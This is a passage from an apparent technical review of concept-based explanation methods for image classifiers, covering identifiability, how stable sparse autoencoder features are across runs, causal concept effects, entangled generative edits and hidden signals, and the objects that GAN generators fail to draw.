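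The last test used a ResNet50 trained on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with labelled attributes. The disjoint-mechanisms method looked for 30 concepts in a 512-dimensional space. The first concept ran from black birds to white ones and correlated strongly with the label "primary color: white". The 30 concepts usually matched the labelled attributes more closely than those found by PCA and ICA. But nobody knows the true factors behind these photographs, so the result supports the method's usefulness but doesn't confirm that it recovered those factors.

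Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images rarely meet their conditions strictly. For example, dimming the light changes every pixel, and pupil size and iris colour change some of the same pixels. The method seems best suited to concepts that occupy separate parts of an image.

### What the classifier's output adds

Locatello and colleagues' theorem applies to learning from images alone, whereas StylEx, DISSECT and the VAE methods also use a classifier's output. That output can separate what the classifier responds to from what it ignores, but it can still leave much about the concepts undetermined, as it does for a linear classifier of two correlated factors.

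Let pupil size $z_1$ and ear length $z_2$ be normal with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and let the "dog" score be $z_1$ alone. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method needs independent sliders that reproduce the data. The best solution is

$$z_1 = \alpha, \qquad z_2 = 0.6\,\alpha + 0.8\,\beta.$$

The score depends only on the causal slider $\alpha$, not on $\beta$, which is the separation the method is designed to produce. But raising $\alpha$ by 1 also lengthens the ears by 0.6, so the user sees pupils and ears grow together, although the classifier ignores ears.

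If the score is $z_1 + z_2$ instead, the best single causal slider raises both factors by 0.89, much as it combined pupils and ears in the earlier example, where the factors were uncorrelated. Adding a second causal slider doesn't separate them, because the two sliders together determine both factors, and rotating the sliders doesn't change their mutual information with the output.

StylEx doesn't require independent coordinates, so its generator could have one for pupils, one for ears, and one that mixes the two. Raising the pupil or ear coordinate by 1 adds 1 to the classifier's score. A step of the same length along the mixed coordinate raises both by 0.71 and adds 1.41. AttFind would pick the mixed coordinate first because it has the largest effect. Giving the generator the classifier's output doesn't prevent this, since a dog with slightly larger pupils and a dog with slightly longer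 ears have the same score.

DISSECT requires several controls that each produce the requested score and that another network can tell apart. To raise the score by 2, one of two controls could enlarge the pupils by 2 and the other could lengthen the ears by 2. Alternatively, the first could enlarge the pupils by 1.5 and lengthen the ears by 0.5, while the second enlarges the pupils by 0.5 and lengthens the ears by 1.5. Both pairs meet both requirements.

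A non-linear classifier can reveal more than a linear one, whose gradient has the same direction in every photograph. If the score is the larger of $z_1$ and $z_2$, it depends only on pupils in some photographs and only on ears in others, and that pattern shows where to divide them. DISSECT's test with a red object or a cyan floor had this non-linear form, which may have made the two reasons easier to separate.

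### Comparing many classes

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) shows that concepts can also be identified from differences between classes, without assuming linear mixtures or separate pixels. In its model, a smooth, invertible function turns concepts into an image. Some concepts depend on the class, such as a shark's sleek body, and others don't, such as the lighting.

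Comparing two classes separates the concepts that only one of them has from the other class's concepts. If sharks are sleek predators and turtles have shells, the comparison separates "sleek" and "predator" from "shell", but doesn't by itself separate "sleek" from "predator". The full theorem needs a condition Zheng and colleagues call *structural diversity*. For each concept, there must be a group of classes in which exactly one class has it, while every other concept occurs in at least one of the remaining classes.

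The letters A to F from Tran and colleagues' experiment have this pattern. B has a right stroke and E doesn't, but E has both of the other strokes. D plays the same role for the middle stroke, and A for the bottom one. (The letters only illustrate the pattern, since the theorem assumes that concepts vary continuously and the strokes are on or off.)

With only two classes, such as dogs and cats, the condition can hold for at most two concepts, one that only dogs have and one that only cats have. Most of StylEx's classifiers had two classes, so the theorem can't guarantee that StylEx's longer lists of attributes are the right ones.

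The guarantee also assumes that the learned model exactly matches the distribution of images in each class and uses as few links between classes and concepts as possible, and that the classes in the data affect the concepts in sufficiently varied ways. Zheng and colleagues report supporting results on artificial data and five real datasets. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees recovery of what distinguishes the classes, and a classifier may use only part of that.

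### Do repeated runs find the same concepts?

Nobody knows the true concepts of a real network, so researchers often use a weaker test of whether two training runs with different random seeds return the same concepts. They pair the concepts from the two runs so that the average cosine similarity within each pair is as high as possible. An average of 1 means the two sets of concepts are identical.

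Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2,000 concepts on DINOv2, a version of DINO. A common kind of sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the largest activations, scored 0.542. Two variants of NMF, which is less accurate, scored 0.925 and 0.933. Their archetypal sparse autoencoder, which restricts each concept to a weighted average of k-means cluster centres plus a small deviation, scored 0.927 and was nearly as accurate as the common kind.

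Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced that stability to the starting point. All of the archetypal runs began from the same cluster centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training. The researchers started an ordinary sparse autoencoder from the same centres and compared pairs of runs on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits. The distance in the table is 1 minus the average cosine.

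| Sparse autoencoder | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

The ordinary autoencoder was more stable than the archetypal one when given the same advantage. On a small language model, Brzozowski and Chung also started the archetypal runs from different points. The distance between runs fell to about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary autoencoders. They tested only one class of image and one layer of one language model, and didn't try other settings. Still, the original comparison can't support the claim that the archetypal restriction makes independent runs converge.

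Agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the concepts are correct, since SVD returns the same mixture of stripes and grass every time. Fel and colleagues also ran a test with known answers, using collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20. They checked whether a single concept could indicate that each object was present. On DINOv2, the archetypal version was right 94% of the time and the common version 81%. If the objects appear equally often, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, so the common version did less well than its score suggests.

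Much of the other evidence comes from language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two runs shared only 30% of their 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% of the features in a smaller dictionary on Pythia 160M. Many features that appeared in only one run had clear explanations, so an auditor who finds a readable concept can't assume another run would have found it.

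Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run. This resembles the rotation problem, in which the data determine the plane but not the axes. Removing unstable features affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, so the more reproducible features seem to matter more.

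Agreement also depends on the training settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could.

Some newer methods increase the agreement. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) ties the direction that detects each feature to the direction that rebuilds it, which made runs on language models more similar. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the autoencoder with a form of sparse coding and found more consistent groups of concepts in CLIP, a model that connects images with text.

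*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between two runs on PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model. But more than 99.5% of the features best matched the feature at the same position in the other dictionary. Independent runs would list their features in different orders, so these two runs probably started from a shared dictionary, as the archetypal runs did.

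Matching directions may also be the wrong test for someone who wants to know what a concept does. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares both the directions of matched features in DINOv2 and the effects of removing them. The share of pairs with sufficiently similar effects on the output rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

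## Does editing a concept show that the classifier relies on it?

A concept can be easy to recognise and turn up in every training run even though the classifier ignores it. This usually happens because the concept is correlated with something the classifier does use. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) give the example of a classifier that recognises bicycles in photographs where cars and bicycles often appear together. If we edited out the cars and the "bicycle" score stayed the same, we would know that the classifier doesn't rely on cars. A method that looks for properties correlated with the score could still report "car".

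Editing an image gives better evidence than correlation that a classifier relies on a concept. But it only shows that something in the edit changed the classifier's score, which may not be the concept a viewer would name.

### The effect of one concept

The causal concept effect compares the classifier's average output with a concept present and with the same concept absent:

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)\big],$$

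where $f$ is the classifier, $I$ is the image and $C$ is the concept. As in information flow, $do$ means setting the concept instead of observing it. Someone has to name $C$ first, so CaCE can test a concept that another method has reported but can't discover one.

Goyal and colleagues tested TCAV on a network that distinguished horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar left its prediction unchanged. The causal effect of colour was therefore 0, but TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class caused the high score.

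For example, suppose a layer has one activation for orientation and one for colour, and the "vertical" score depends only on the first. If most green bars are vertical, the direction that separates green examples from red ones may lean slightly towards "vertical", say $(0.1, 1)$. A small step in that direction then raises the "vertical" score for every image. TCAV counts only the sign of the change, so even this slight lean produces a TCAV score of 1.0.

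### What each kind of edit changes

TCAV's tiny steps and CRAFT's larger ones both change activations rather than images, so they may create activations that no image produces. If the activations for whiskers and fur always rise together in real images, raising only the whisker activations tests the classifier on a combination that those images never produce. We may therefore learn little about how it classifies real images.

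*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) tested how many such changes persist when turned into images. Its method moves an image's representation along one concept direction, then uses a diffusion model to turn the new representation into a picture. A linear copy of the classifier predicts whether the move will change the decision. The real classifier is then run on the picture, and the method encodes the picture again to check that the concept moved in the requested direction.

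They selected the training images for a classifier that distinguished fireboats from lifeboats so that jets of water became a shortcut. For the water-jet direction, the linear copy predicted 444 changed decisions, and 92 of them passed both later checks. For another direction, which an automatic labelling method had named "hertfordshire", it predicted 309, the second-highest count before any images were generated, but only 4 passed both checks.

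Some of these losses may come from the linear copy or the diffusion model rather than from impossible activations. The method keeps each concept within the range found in real images, but it doesn't restrict how concepts are combined. Whatever the cause, an auditor who trusted the 309 predicted changes would have greatly overestimated the importance of "hertfordshire".

Removing a segment changes the pixels, so the classifier at least receives a picture, though often an odd one. If we cover a basketball player's jersey with grey, the score may fall because the jersey is gone, because the classifier wasn't trained on grey patches with sharp edges, or because the patch also hides the torso. The outline of the patch may also still show where the player was. Inserting a segment into a blank background has a similar problem, since the training photographs don't contain isolated jerseys. *Explaining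 in Style* makes the related criticism that a method which explains a decision by swapping patches between two photographs often produces unrealistic images.

A generative model can fill the hole with plausible background instead. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses object removal to test the explanations of models that answer questions about images. The researchers audited 141 random examples and found that the edit and the description of the change were both correct in 124. About one in eight had an error, even though removing an object should be easier to check than changing the texture of skin.

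StylEx and similar methods change a latent vector, and the generator then redraws the whole image. This avoids grey patches, but any part of the image can change.

| Evidence | What changes | How a false positive can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Directional derivative | Activations, by a tiny amount | The direction includes a correlated property, or no image produces the new activations |
| Removing or inserting a segment | Pixels in one area | The classifier responds to the patch itself, or to something else in the segment |
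| Generated edit | A latent vector, and through it the whole image | The image also changes in ways that viewers overlook or can't see |

### Glasses or wrinkles?

Suppose a classifier of perceived age computes its "old" score as twice the amount of wrinkles and ignores glasses. One coordinate of the generator adds 1 unit of glasses and 0.5 units of wrinkles, perhaps because older people in the training photographs wear glasses more often. Raising this coordinate changes the score by

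$$2 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 1 = 1.$$

Suppose an edit adds glasses to a face but also slightly deepens the lines around the mouth, and the classifier's score rises because of the lines. A viewer who notices only the glasses could wrongly report that the classifier uses glasses. This can happen even if the edit is realistic and every viewer agrees that the change is "glasses".

In the StylEx user study, everyone described the age classifier's top coordinate as "glasses". This shows that glasses were the most visible change. But the edit may also have changed something else that moved the score, and the study couldn't have detected that.

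Entangled edits can also affect different images differently. *Concept Lens* (Jeong, Li et al., 2024) examined directions in a StyleGAN2 trained on cat faces. One direction closed the eyes of most cats, but it also opened the mouths of some and failed to close the eyes of kittens, which rarely had closed eyes in the dataset. An auditor who checked only a few cats could miss these problems and conclude that the direction only closes eyes.

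In the 2026 study by Bender and colleagues, a direction named "tracks" turned out to change more than its name suggested. On a classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars, it changed 40 decisions that passed the study's checks. The pictures showed that it often recomposed the whole scene into a view down a receding track, rather than just adding rails. Some of these pictures had no railway car, and the classifier called the empty track a freight car. Encoding the edited picture again confirms that the intended concept changed, but not that everything else stayed the same.

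Edits made by a second method can expose the mistake about glasses. Suppose another generator adds 1 unit of glasses but only 0.1 units of wrinkles, so that the score rises by 0.2. If glasses were responsible, both edits should have raised the score by about 1. Someone who suspects wrinkles and can measure them in both pictures can even calculate the two effects. Let $a$ be the effect of one unit of glasses and $b$ the effect of one unit of wrinkles:

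$$a + 0.5b = 1, \qquad a + 0.1b = 0.2.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $0.4b = 0.8$, so $b = 2$ and $a = 0$.

This works only if the second method mixes the two properties in a different proportion. A generator trained on the same photographs may also add 0.5 units of wrinkles, and then both edits give the same wrong answer. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, use a ready-made GAN that was not trained against the classifier, so their method is a possible source of second edits. But it also changes attributes that tend to occur with the one being edited. They regard this as a sign that the edits are realistic, but it is the same problem for someone trying to separate glasses from wrinkles.

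Goyal and colleagues have the same worry about the VAE they use to estimate causal effects, since it may generate cars whenever they request bicycles. So they compare its estimates with exact effects in artificial settings where they can change a single concept directly.

We can avoid the generator by using real pairs of images. For example, we could photograph the same people with and without glasses, a minute apart and in the same light. Their wrinkles would stay the same, and so would the classifier's score. If we compared different people instead, and those with glasses had 0.5 more units of wrinkles on average, their average scores would differ by 1 and we would again mistake the effect of wrinkles for an effect of glasses. It is easy to photograph someone with and without glasses, but we can't add and remove a lesion on a living retina.

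### Signals that nobody can see

Viewers could find the extra wrinkles if they looked closely. The generator might also change the score with a pattern that no person can see, which would be more worrying.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) shows that a generator can learn something like this without anyone intending it. CycleGAN trains one network $F$ to turn images of one kind into another, such as aerial photographs into maps, and a second network $G$ to turn them back. Its reversal loss is

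$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|,$$

where $x$ is a photograph and $y$ is a map. A map leaves out much of what the photograph shows, so $G$ should be unable to recover it. CycleGAN solved the problem by hiding information about the photograph in the map as a nearly imperceptible, high-frequency signal. The map still looked realistic. The paper compares this training to training a generator of adversarial examples.

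Progressive Exaggeration and DISSECT also use a reversal loss. Like StylEx, they train the generator with gradients from the classifier. With these gradients, the generator can learn to change pixels in whatever way produces a particular score, even if the change means nothing to people. StylEx's generator receives the classifier's output as an input. It could use that output to vary how many signs of disease it draws, but it could also add a faint pattern whose strength depends on the output.

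StylEx's perfect flip rate on retinal images could mean that the generator learned to draw signs of disease, or that it learned to add a pattern that people can't see but the classifier responds to. The edits contain recognisable signs of disease, which favours the first explanation. But the same edit could contain both a visible lesion and an invisible pattern, and the flip rate doesn't separate their effects.

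Two of the usual losses make hidden signals harder to use. The adversarial loss penalises patterns that the discriminator can use to distinguish edited images from real photographs. The reconstruction loss penalises differences from the original, but mostly limits how strong a signal can be. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 1/255 adds only about 0.004 to the average difference per pixel. Neither loss rules out a weak pattern that the discriminator hasn't learned to detect.

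Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, train a second classifier from different random weights to imitate the first, then check whether the edited images also change the second classifier's prediction. An edit that exploits peculiarities of the first classifier's weights should usually fail to change the second's prediction.

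The results varied greatly with the classifier. On an ordinary smile classifier, the diffusion method DiME changed the prediction for every image, and 91% of these changes also held on the second classifier. The researchers then added a small copyright tag to the photographs so that it correlated with smiling, and trained a new smile classifier. DiME still changed the prediction for 88.5% of images, so judged by flip rate alone it would have looked almost as good as before. But only 12.4% of these changes held on the second classifier, which is about 11% of all images.

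DiME uses a diffusion model to keep its edits realistic, so realism alone is evidently not enough, but it does help. In an experiment on artificial pictures of squares, Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model from their method, SCE, and the share of changes that held on the second classifier dropped from 96.1% to 41.4%. SCE also searches with a smoothed copy of the classifier, because even among realistic images a classifier can react strongly to small changes in ways that don't reflect its general behavior.

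The test can be wrong in both directions. If the second classifier relies less on a criterion that the first uses, a good edit will fail. The second classifier may also share the first one's weaknesses. Bender and colleagues (2026) point out that some adversarial patterns fool many models, so an edit that means nothing to people can still pass. They suspect that SCE's high scores on faces come partly from the masks and textures it paints on them.

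For this reason, they give more weight to a test that uses the edits as training data. A person or a reference classifier first decides whether an edit changed the property that defines the class or only a spurious one. If only a spurious feature changed, the edited image keeps its original label and joins the training set. Retraining should then make the classifier less dependent on that feature, and reduce its errors on real pictures in which the feature and the class no longer go together. The *gain* is the share of errors that disappears:

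$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}.$$

The classifier shouldn't learn anything useful about such pictures from an invisible pattern. On a classifier of blond hair, the two tests ranked the methods in opposite orders. SCE's changes held on another model more often than the newer method's (96.5% against 82.7%), but its gain was smaller (23.4% against 35.5%). The SCE figures come from a single run, so the exact difference is uncertain.

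The gain is a rough measure, and it depends on who judges the edits. Calculating it also requires real test images with labels for the spurious feature. For the railway cars, retraining on the "tracks" edits raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, a gain of 21.6%. But the original classifier had misclassified only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. With so few errors to correct, the gain is weak evidence that the classifier relied on tracks.

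An auditor could also slightly blur both the original and the edited picture and check whether the difference in score remains. Blurring should weaken a high-frequency signal like CycleGAN's. However, a classifier that relies on fine texture would also fail this check.

### The answer depends on the assumed causes

The glasses example assumed that age leads to both glasses and wrinkles, and that glasses don't cause wrinkles. If wearing glasses did wrinkle the skin, putting them on would raise the score by 1, and "glasses" would be a defensible answer. The two properties occur together in photographs under either account, so we can't tell from the photographs alone which is right. Making a causal claim about a coordinate requires assuming a causal graph, a diagram of which properties influence which.

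O'Shaughnessy and colleagues could treat mutual information as causal influence because their model makes the latent factors independent. Goyal and colleagues allow concepts to correlate, but assume that we can change one without changing the others. They note that this assumption may fail for mutually exclusive concepts, such as day and night.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, let concepts influence one another. Their framework has a causal model of the concepts, a mapping from concepts to images, and the classifier. Setting one concept first changes the concepts that depend on it. The mapping then turns the new set of concepts into an image, and the classifier judges it. For a concept $v$ and a prediction $\hat{y}$, both either 0 or 1, the *probability of sufficiency* is

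$$P\big(\hat{y}_{do(v=1)} = 1 \mid v = 0,\ \hat{y} = 0\big).$$

This is the probability that adding the concept would change the prediction to 1, among images that have neither.

Suppose a classifier outputs "old" exactly when a face has wrinkles, and we measure the probability of sufficiency for the concept "age" on young, smooth faces. If the causal model contains an arrow from age to wrinkles, and ageing would wrinkle 60% of these faces, the probability is 0.6. If the model has no such arrow, the faces stay smooth when we set their age to "old", and the probability is 0, even though the classifier is the same. The first number measures how often the classifier would output "old" if these people aged, and the second measures whether it responds to anything about age besides wrinkles. An explanation that reports only a score of 0.6 for age is easy to misread, and Bjøru and colleagues stress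 that people must interpret an explanation under the assumptions that produced it.

The framework also assumes that no factor outside the causal model influences two concepts at once. If strong sunlight both wrinkled people's skin and led them to wear sunglasses, the model would have to include sunlight. When experts know which concepts affect which, but not how strongly, the framework can give a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

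*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026), a study of classifiers that look for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, shows how such assumptions enter an audit. The researchers planted biases of known strength in some of the classifiers by removing selected patients from the training data. They then generated 16 versions of each patient's image, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages, and measured how often the classifier's decision changed.

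The measures mostly rose with the strength of the planted bias, so they are useful for comparing classifiers. The absolute numbers are harder to interpret. In a test on X-rays from a different source, the classifier without a planted bias changed its decision in 14.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% for the one with the strongest sex bias and 17.4% for the one with the strongest age bias. The first classifier may have learned biases from the data, or the generator may have changed more than age and sex, and these percentages don't show which. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on a realistic generator and a valid causal model, and recommend checking the generator separately.

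The method's causal graph also lists lung size as a separate influence on the image, and the method holds such influences fixed when it changes the patient's sex. But men's lungs are larger on average. If a classifier treated men and women differently only because of lung size, this edit would leave its decisions unchanged, while an edit that let lung size change with sex would alter some of them.

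### Should the classifier guide the edits at all?

He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, argue that edits guided by the classifier inherit its biases and failures, such as shortcuts and badly calibrated probabilities, rather than showing realistic differences between the classes. Their alternative uses no classifier and compares two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours.

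An encoder first turns each image into a StyleGAN2 latent vector. Another network splits the vector into a common part, shared by both sets of images, and a salient part, specific to one set. The two parts must add up to the original vector. One opposing network uses the common part to predict which set an image came from, and others use it to predict the salient part. Training makes both predictions as hard as possible, so that information about the class moves into the salient part. Swapping the salient parts of two images then gives each the characteristics of the other's class.

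On the brain scans, a separate classifier assigned 93.9% of the swapped images to the intended class. Without the opposing networks, the figure was 53.5%, close to chance. The method therefore seems good at changing what distinguishes the two sets.

But the method's edits describe the data, not any particular classifier. Suppose one melanoma classifier relies on jagged borders and another on surgical ink. The method uses neither classifier, so it produces the same edits for both, and an auditor couldn't tell from them how the classifiers differ. The method can also pick up shortcuts. If ink appears mainly in the melanoma photographs, it distinguishes the two sets and belongs in the salient part.

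Someone who wants to understand a classifier wants the edit to inherit the classifier's biases. *Explaining in Style* suggests using StylEx to find them. Bender and colleagues (2025) argue that a poor-quality edit that correctly reveals the features a classifier uses is worth more than a beautiful one that doesn't. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) likewise reports a call to put faithfulness before plausibility, and warns that an external encoder that isn't aligned with the classifier may introduce its own bias.

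He and Gori's objection is stronger for hidden signals. A classifier can really be sensitive to an invisible pattern, but an edit that exploits this sensitivity while showing a jagged border misleads an auditor about the reason for the decision. Their method could help by providing a second set of edits. Since its generator never receives gradients from the classifier under audit, it could fool that classifier only by accident. If the swapped images also change the classifier's decision, a hidden signal becomes a less likely explanation. However, the swap changes all the class-specific properties at once, so an auditor would still have to find out which ones mattered.

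## Which decision criteria can each kind of method miss?

An auditor can catch a wrongly reported concept by editing it and checking the classifier's output, but can't run this check on a criterion the method leaves out. How likely a method is to miss a criterion depends on what the criterion looks like, which images the search uses and what its generator can produce.

### Parts, sizes and colours

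Parts and textures that fill a patch of the image are the easiest criteria to find, and every kind of method has found some, such as the lettering on police vans and the strokes of a letter. ACE can still miss a very small part. Its finest setting cuts an image into 80 segments, so each covers 1.25% of the image on average. A retinal deposit that covers 0.1% of the image would fill less than a tenth of an average segment, and ACE would probably group that segment with segments of healthy tissue.

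Size is harder for ACE to capture because it enlarges every segment to the same dimensions. Ghorbani and colleagues show two car windows that ended up in the same concept, although one was twice as big as the other. This suits someone who wants a single concept of "window", but it would hide a criterion that depended on the window's size. Enlarging preserves colour, and ACE did find a concept for blue. But if all of a class's photographs have a slight yellow tint, every segment has it too, so the tint doesn't distinguish any cluster. *Explaining in Style* likewise says example patches are a poor way to show properties that have no particular location.

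Methods that look for activation directions can use whole images, which preserve size and overall colour, but they can find these properties only if the layer encodes them. For example, Leemann and colleagues found a direction from black birds to white ones.

Binary switches are less suited to properties such as the slant of a letter. Tran and colleagues leave slant to the global variants, which should not affect the classifier. If a classifier did use slant, training might push a switch to represent it. But their regulariser penalises changes that add ink in some places and remove it in others, as tilting a letter does.

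A generator can change size directly. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested DISSECT on artificial skin lesions, one of its five controls changed the lesion's diameter, which they had planted in the data as a sign of melanoma. Another changed surgical markings and colour together, so DISSECT found both but didn't separate them.

### Missing parts and spatial relations

A classifier may label a letter "E" partly because it has no right stroke. ACE examines only images of the class it is explaining, and no segment of an E shows a right stroke, so ACE can't form the concept "right stroke". CRAFT has the same problem because it takes its crops from images that the classifier assigns to the class. A method that learns one set of directions for all classes could find right strokes in B and D, then show that they lower the "E" score.

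Switches are good at revealing when a classifier relies on the absence of a feature, because flipping a switch can add the missing feature. Tran and colleagues, for example, turn an E into a B by adding a right stroke. Generator search can also add missing features, as when DISSECT added surgical markings to harmless lesions. The user then has to work out that the absence of markings counted in favour of "harmless".

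Spatial relations are difficult for most methods to detect. Suppose a classifier accepts a face only if the eyes are above the mouth. ACE would return eyes and mouths but not their arrangement. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only concepts that are groups of pixels, and that more abstract ones may be hard to extract automatically. ACE may have missed arrangement as a criterion for the classes that the network failed to recognise in their collage test.

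Late activations can encode an arrangement of parts, but CRAFT averages them over positions within a crop, and ICE factorises each grid position separately. Both methods therefore tend to find individual parts unless the network has already combined those parts into one feature. A switch can represent a stroke in a fixed place, such as on the right, but moving a stroke both adds and removes ink. A generator can rearrange parts more freely. For example, DISSECT's asymmetry control changed how the two halves of a lesion relate. However, AttFind may discard a relation such as the distance between the eyes, as in the earlier example.

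### Two properties that count only together

Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" only if a picture has both property A and property B. The table shows its answer after each edit. Changing a property means adding it if missing and removing it if present.

| Starting picture | Before | Change A | Change B | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | no | no | yes |
| A only | no | no | yes | no |
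| B only | no | yes | no | no |
| Both | yes | no | no | no |

If the picture has neither property, no single edit changes the answer, so a search over single edits finds no concept. If the picture has only A, the search finds B, and if the picture has both properties, the search finds both.

The result therefore depends on the mix of pictures. When the target is "yes", AttFind starts from pictures classified as "no". Suppose 90 of 100 have neither property, five have only A and five have only B, and having both raises the "yes" score by 8. Adding A then raises the score of only the five pictures with B, so the average increase is 0.4. A weak criterion that adds 0.5 to every picture's score ranks higher. If AttFind's threshold is below 0.5, it counts all the pictures as explained after that first edit and stops without reporting A or B.

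Searching in the other direction solves this. With "no" as the target, AttFind starts from pictures that have both properties, and removing either one changes the classifier's answer. The search is therefore worth running for both classes, even when only one decision matters.

The situation is reversed when either property is enough for a "yes", as in DISSECT's test for a red object or a cyan floor. In a scene with both, Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that one control turned the object dark orange and the floor lime, while the other turned them violet and magenta. The controls looked different, as the disentangler requires, but each changed both criteria. In a scene with only the red object, one control turned it orange and the other violet, so the user got two "concepts" for one criterion.

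CRAFT is less vulnerable to either problem because it starts from images of the class and weakens several concepts at once. However, it can only test concepts its factorisation has found.

AttFind measures changes in the logit, not just in the answer, and this sometimes makes the combination easier to find. Let $a$ and $b$ equal 1 if A and B are present and 0 otherwise, and suppose

$$\text{logit} = -6 + 4a + 4b.$$

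The probability of "yes" is 0.2% with neither property, 12% with one and 88% with both. Adding A to a picture with neither doesn't change the answer, but it raises the logit by 4, which AttFind will easily detect. Now suppose instead that

$$\text{logit} = -6 + 8ab.$$

The answers are the same, but adding A or B alone leaves the logit at −6. Logits therefore help if the network adds up separate pieces of evidence and only the final cut-off requires both, but not if an earlier layer responds only to A and B together.

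Testing pairs of edits would find the combination but would take far too long. Counting both directions, a generator with 9,088 coordinates allows 18,176 single edits per picture and about 165 million pairs. StylEx's subset selection avoids testing every pair but can miss such combinations.

### How rare criteria get lost

ACE's random sample of 50 images has a 61% chance of missing a feature that appears in 1% of the class's images, and an 8% chance of missing one that appears in 5%.

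Even if the feature is in the sample, it has to form its own cluster. The 7,250 segments of a class form 25 clusters, averaging 290 segments each. Thirty segments showing a ruler will probably join a larger cluster, and ACE then drops them because they are far from its centre. If they form their own cluster, ACE's frequency rules may remove it. A ruler that appears in ten of the 50 images fails both rules based on the number of images, so its cluster survives only if it has more than 100 segments.

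The number of concepts matters for similar reasons. NMF minimizes the total error in reconstructing the activations, so if the user allows only ten concepts, describing common features well usually reduces the error more than representing a feature found in 1% of the crops. Tran and colleagues use few switches because they expect a few concepts to be enough for many classifications. If that is wrong for a particular classifier, some criteria will have no switch.

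Generator search has an advantage with rare concepts. Surgical ink may appear in only 1% of the photographs, but AttFind can add ink to every lesion image and measure a large average effect. This works only if the generator has learned to draw ink and has a coordinate for it.

### What generators leave out

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) compared how much area each kind of object covered in 10,000 generated images and in 10,000 photographs. Bau, Zhu and colleagues measured the areas with a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes.

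A GAN trained on photographs of churches generated too few people, cars and fences. For bedrooms, the team summarised the differences between generated and real images as a single distance. It was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, the predecessor of the generator in StylEx. Two samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.6. StyleGAN came much closer to the real images than the others but still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

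To see what happened to the missing objects, Bau and colleagues took photographs containing them and looked for the closest image the generator could produce. Searching for the right latent vector didn't work well for such a deep network, so they searched for inputs to its later layers instead. Those layers can produce every image the whole generator can, so any object they can't produce is also impossible for the whole generator. The search reproduced the generator's own images almost perfectly, which suggests that the failures on photographs came from the generator rather than the search.

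The reconstructions left out large human figures and fences entirely, so a viewer had no distorted shape to notice. Rarity doesn't fully explain the omissions, since the church generator left out people even though they were more common in the training photographs than some objects it did draw, such as fountains. The method can only detect omissions among its 336 object classes, so it would miss the absence of other features, such as an unusual texture or a small sign of disease.

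GAN training can tolerate such gaps. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) reports two proposed explanations. The discriminator may be too small to notice what is missing, and training may behave like minimising the reverse KL divergence,

$$\int p_g(x) \log \frac{p_g(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}\,dx,$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated images. If 1% of photographs contain people and the generator omits exactly those, the divergence is only $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$. Drawing an image that never occurs in the data would cost far more.

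Measures of image quality may also miss the problem. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) describes an experiment that gradually replaced generated digits from 1 to 9 with zeros. The standard precision and recall scores for generators didn't change until no other digits were left, although the Fréchet Inception Distance got worse.

Conversely, a generator can draw unrealistic pictures and still cover the criteria. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues shrank DISSECT's generator, another network could tell its images from real ones 99% of the time, but the correlation between the requested probabilities and the classifier's actual ones was 0.82, close to the full-size generator's 0.84. With an even smaller generator, the correlation was 0, so the controls no longer affected the classifier as requested.

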